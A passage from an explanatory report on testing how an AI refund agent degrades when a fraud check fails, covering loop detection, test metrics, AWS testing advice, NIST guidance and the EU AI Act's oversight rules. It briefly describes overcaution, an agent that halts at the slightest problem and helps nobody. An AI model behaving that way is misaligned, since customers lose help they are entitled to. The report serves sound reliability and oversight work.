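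This would work badly for the refund agent, which has only four tools. An ordinary refund followed by the next customer's message uses all four within five calls, which gives the highest H this agent can reach, 1.92 with logarithms to base 2. An agent stuck repeating one account look-up has an H of 0, so the measure would be more likely to flag routine work than the loop. Khanal and colleagues' test program also stopped any run in which an agent repeated the same call three times within six steps, and that simpler rule suits the shop better.

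Four measures together would give the shop a fair picture:

| Measure | How to calculate it for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Task completion | Share of customers' requests that the agent resolves |
| Completion with protections intact | Share resolved with every required check in place |
| Time to switch | From the start of the fault to the last unprotected refund |
| Healthy work kept | Legitimate requests finished on time, as a share of those finished in the same test without the fault |

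Switching time should be measured from the fault, because measuring from the alarm would hide slow detection. In the invented hour, each minute before the switch costs £133. The last measure matters because an agent that stops at the slightest problem never loses a protection but also helps nobody.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends writing down before each test which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable, and how long recovery may take. For the fraud check, the shop might require a switch to the fallback within one minute, no unchecked refunds after that, answers to 95% of questions about orders, and a return to normal within ten minutes of the check's recovery.

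AWS advises running such tests outside production at least monthly and blocking any new release that fails them. It also recommends quarterly exercises in which staff practise the response under time pressure. Passing one test is little evidence that rare failures won't happen. Even if 100 independent tests produce no unprotected refund, about 3% of faults could still lead to one.

### What regulators ask

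The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations show that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge, and make someone responsible for overriding or deactivating a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each organisation sets its own level of acceptable risk.

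The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Articles 14 and 15 cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires human oversight, including the ability to override the system's output and to stop the system in a safe state. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and says backups and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve this. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it detects certain anomalies or when the system leaves set boundaries. A backup with full authority could also count as resilience under Article 15, so meeting the requirement doesn't guarantee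 that a failing system has less power to do harm.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay covers most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains both articles. The shop's refund agent probably falls into neither group, but an agent that decided who qualifies for a welfare payment would probably fall into the first.
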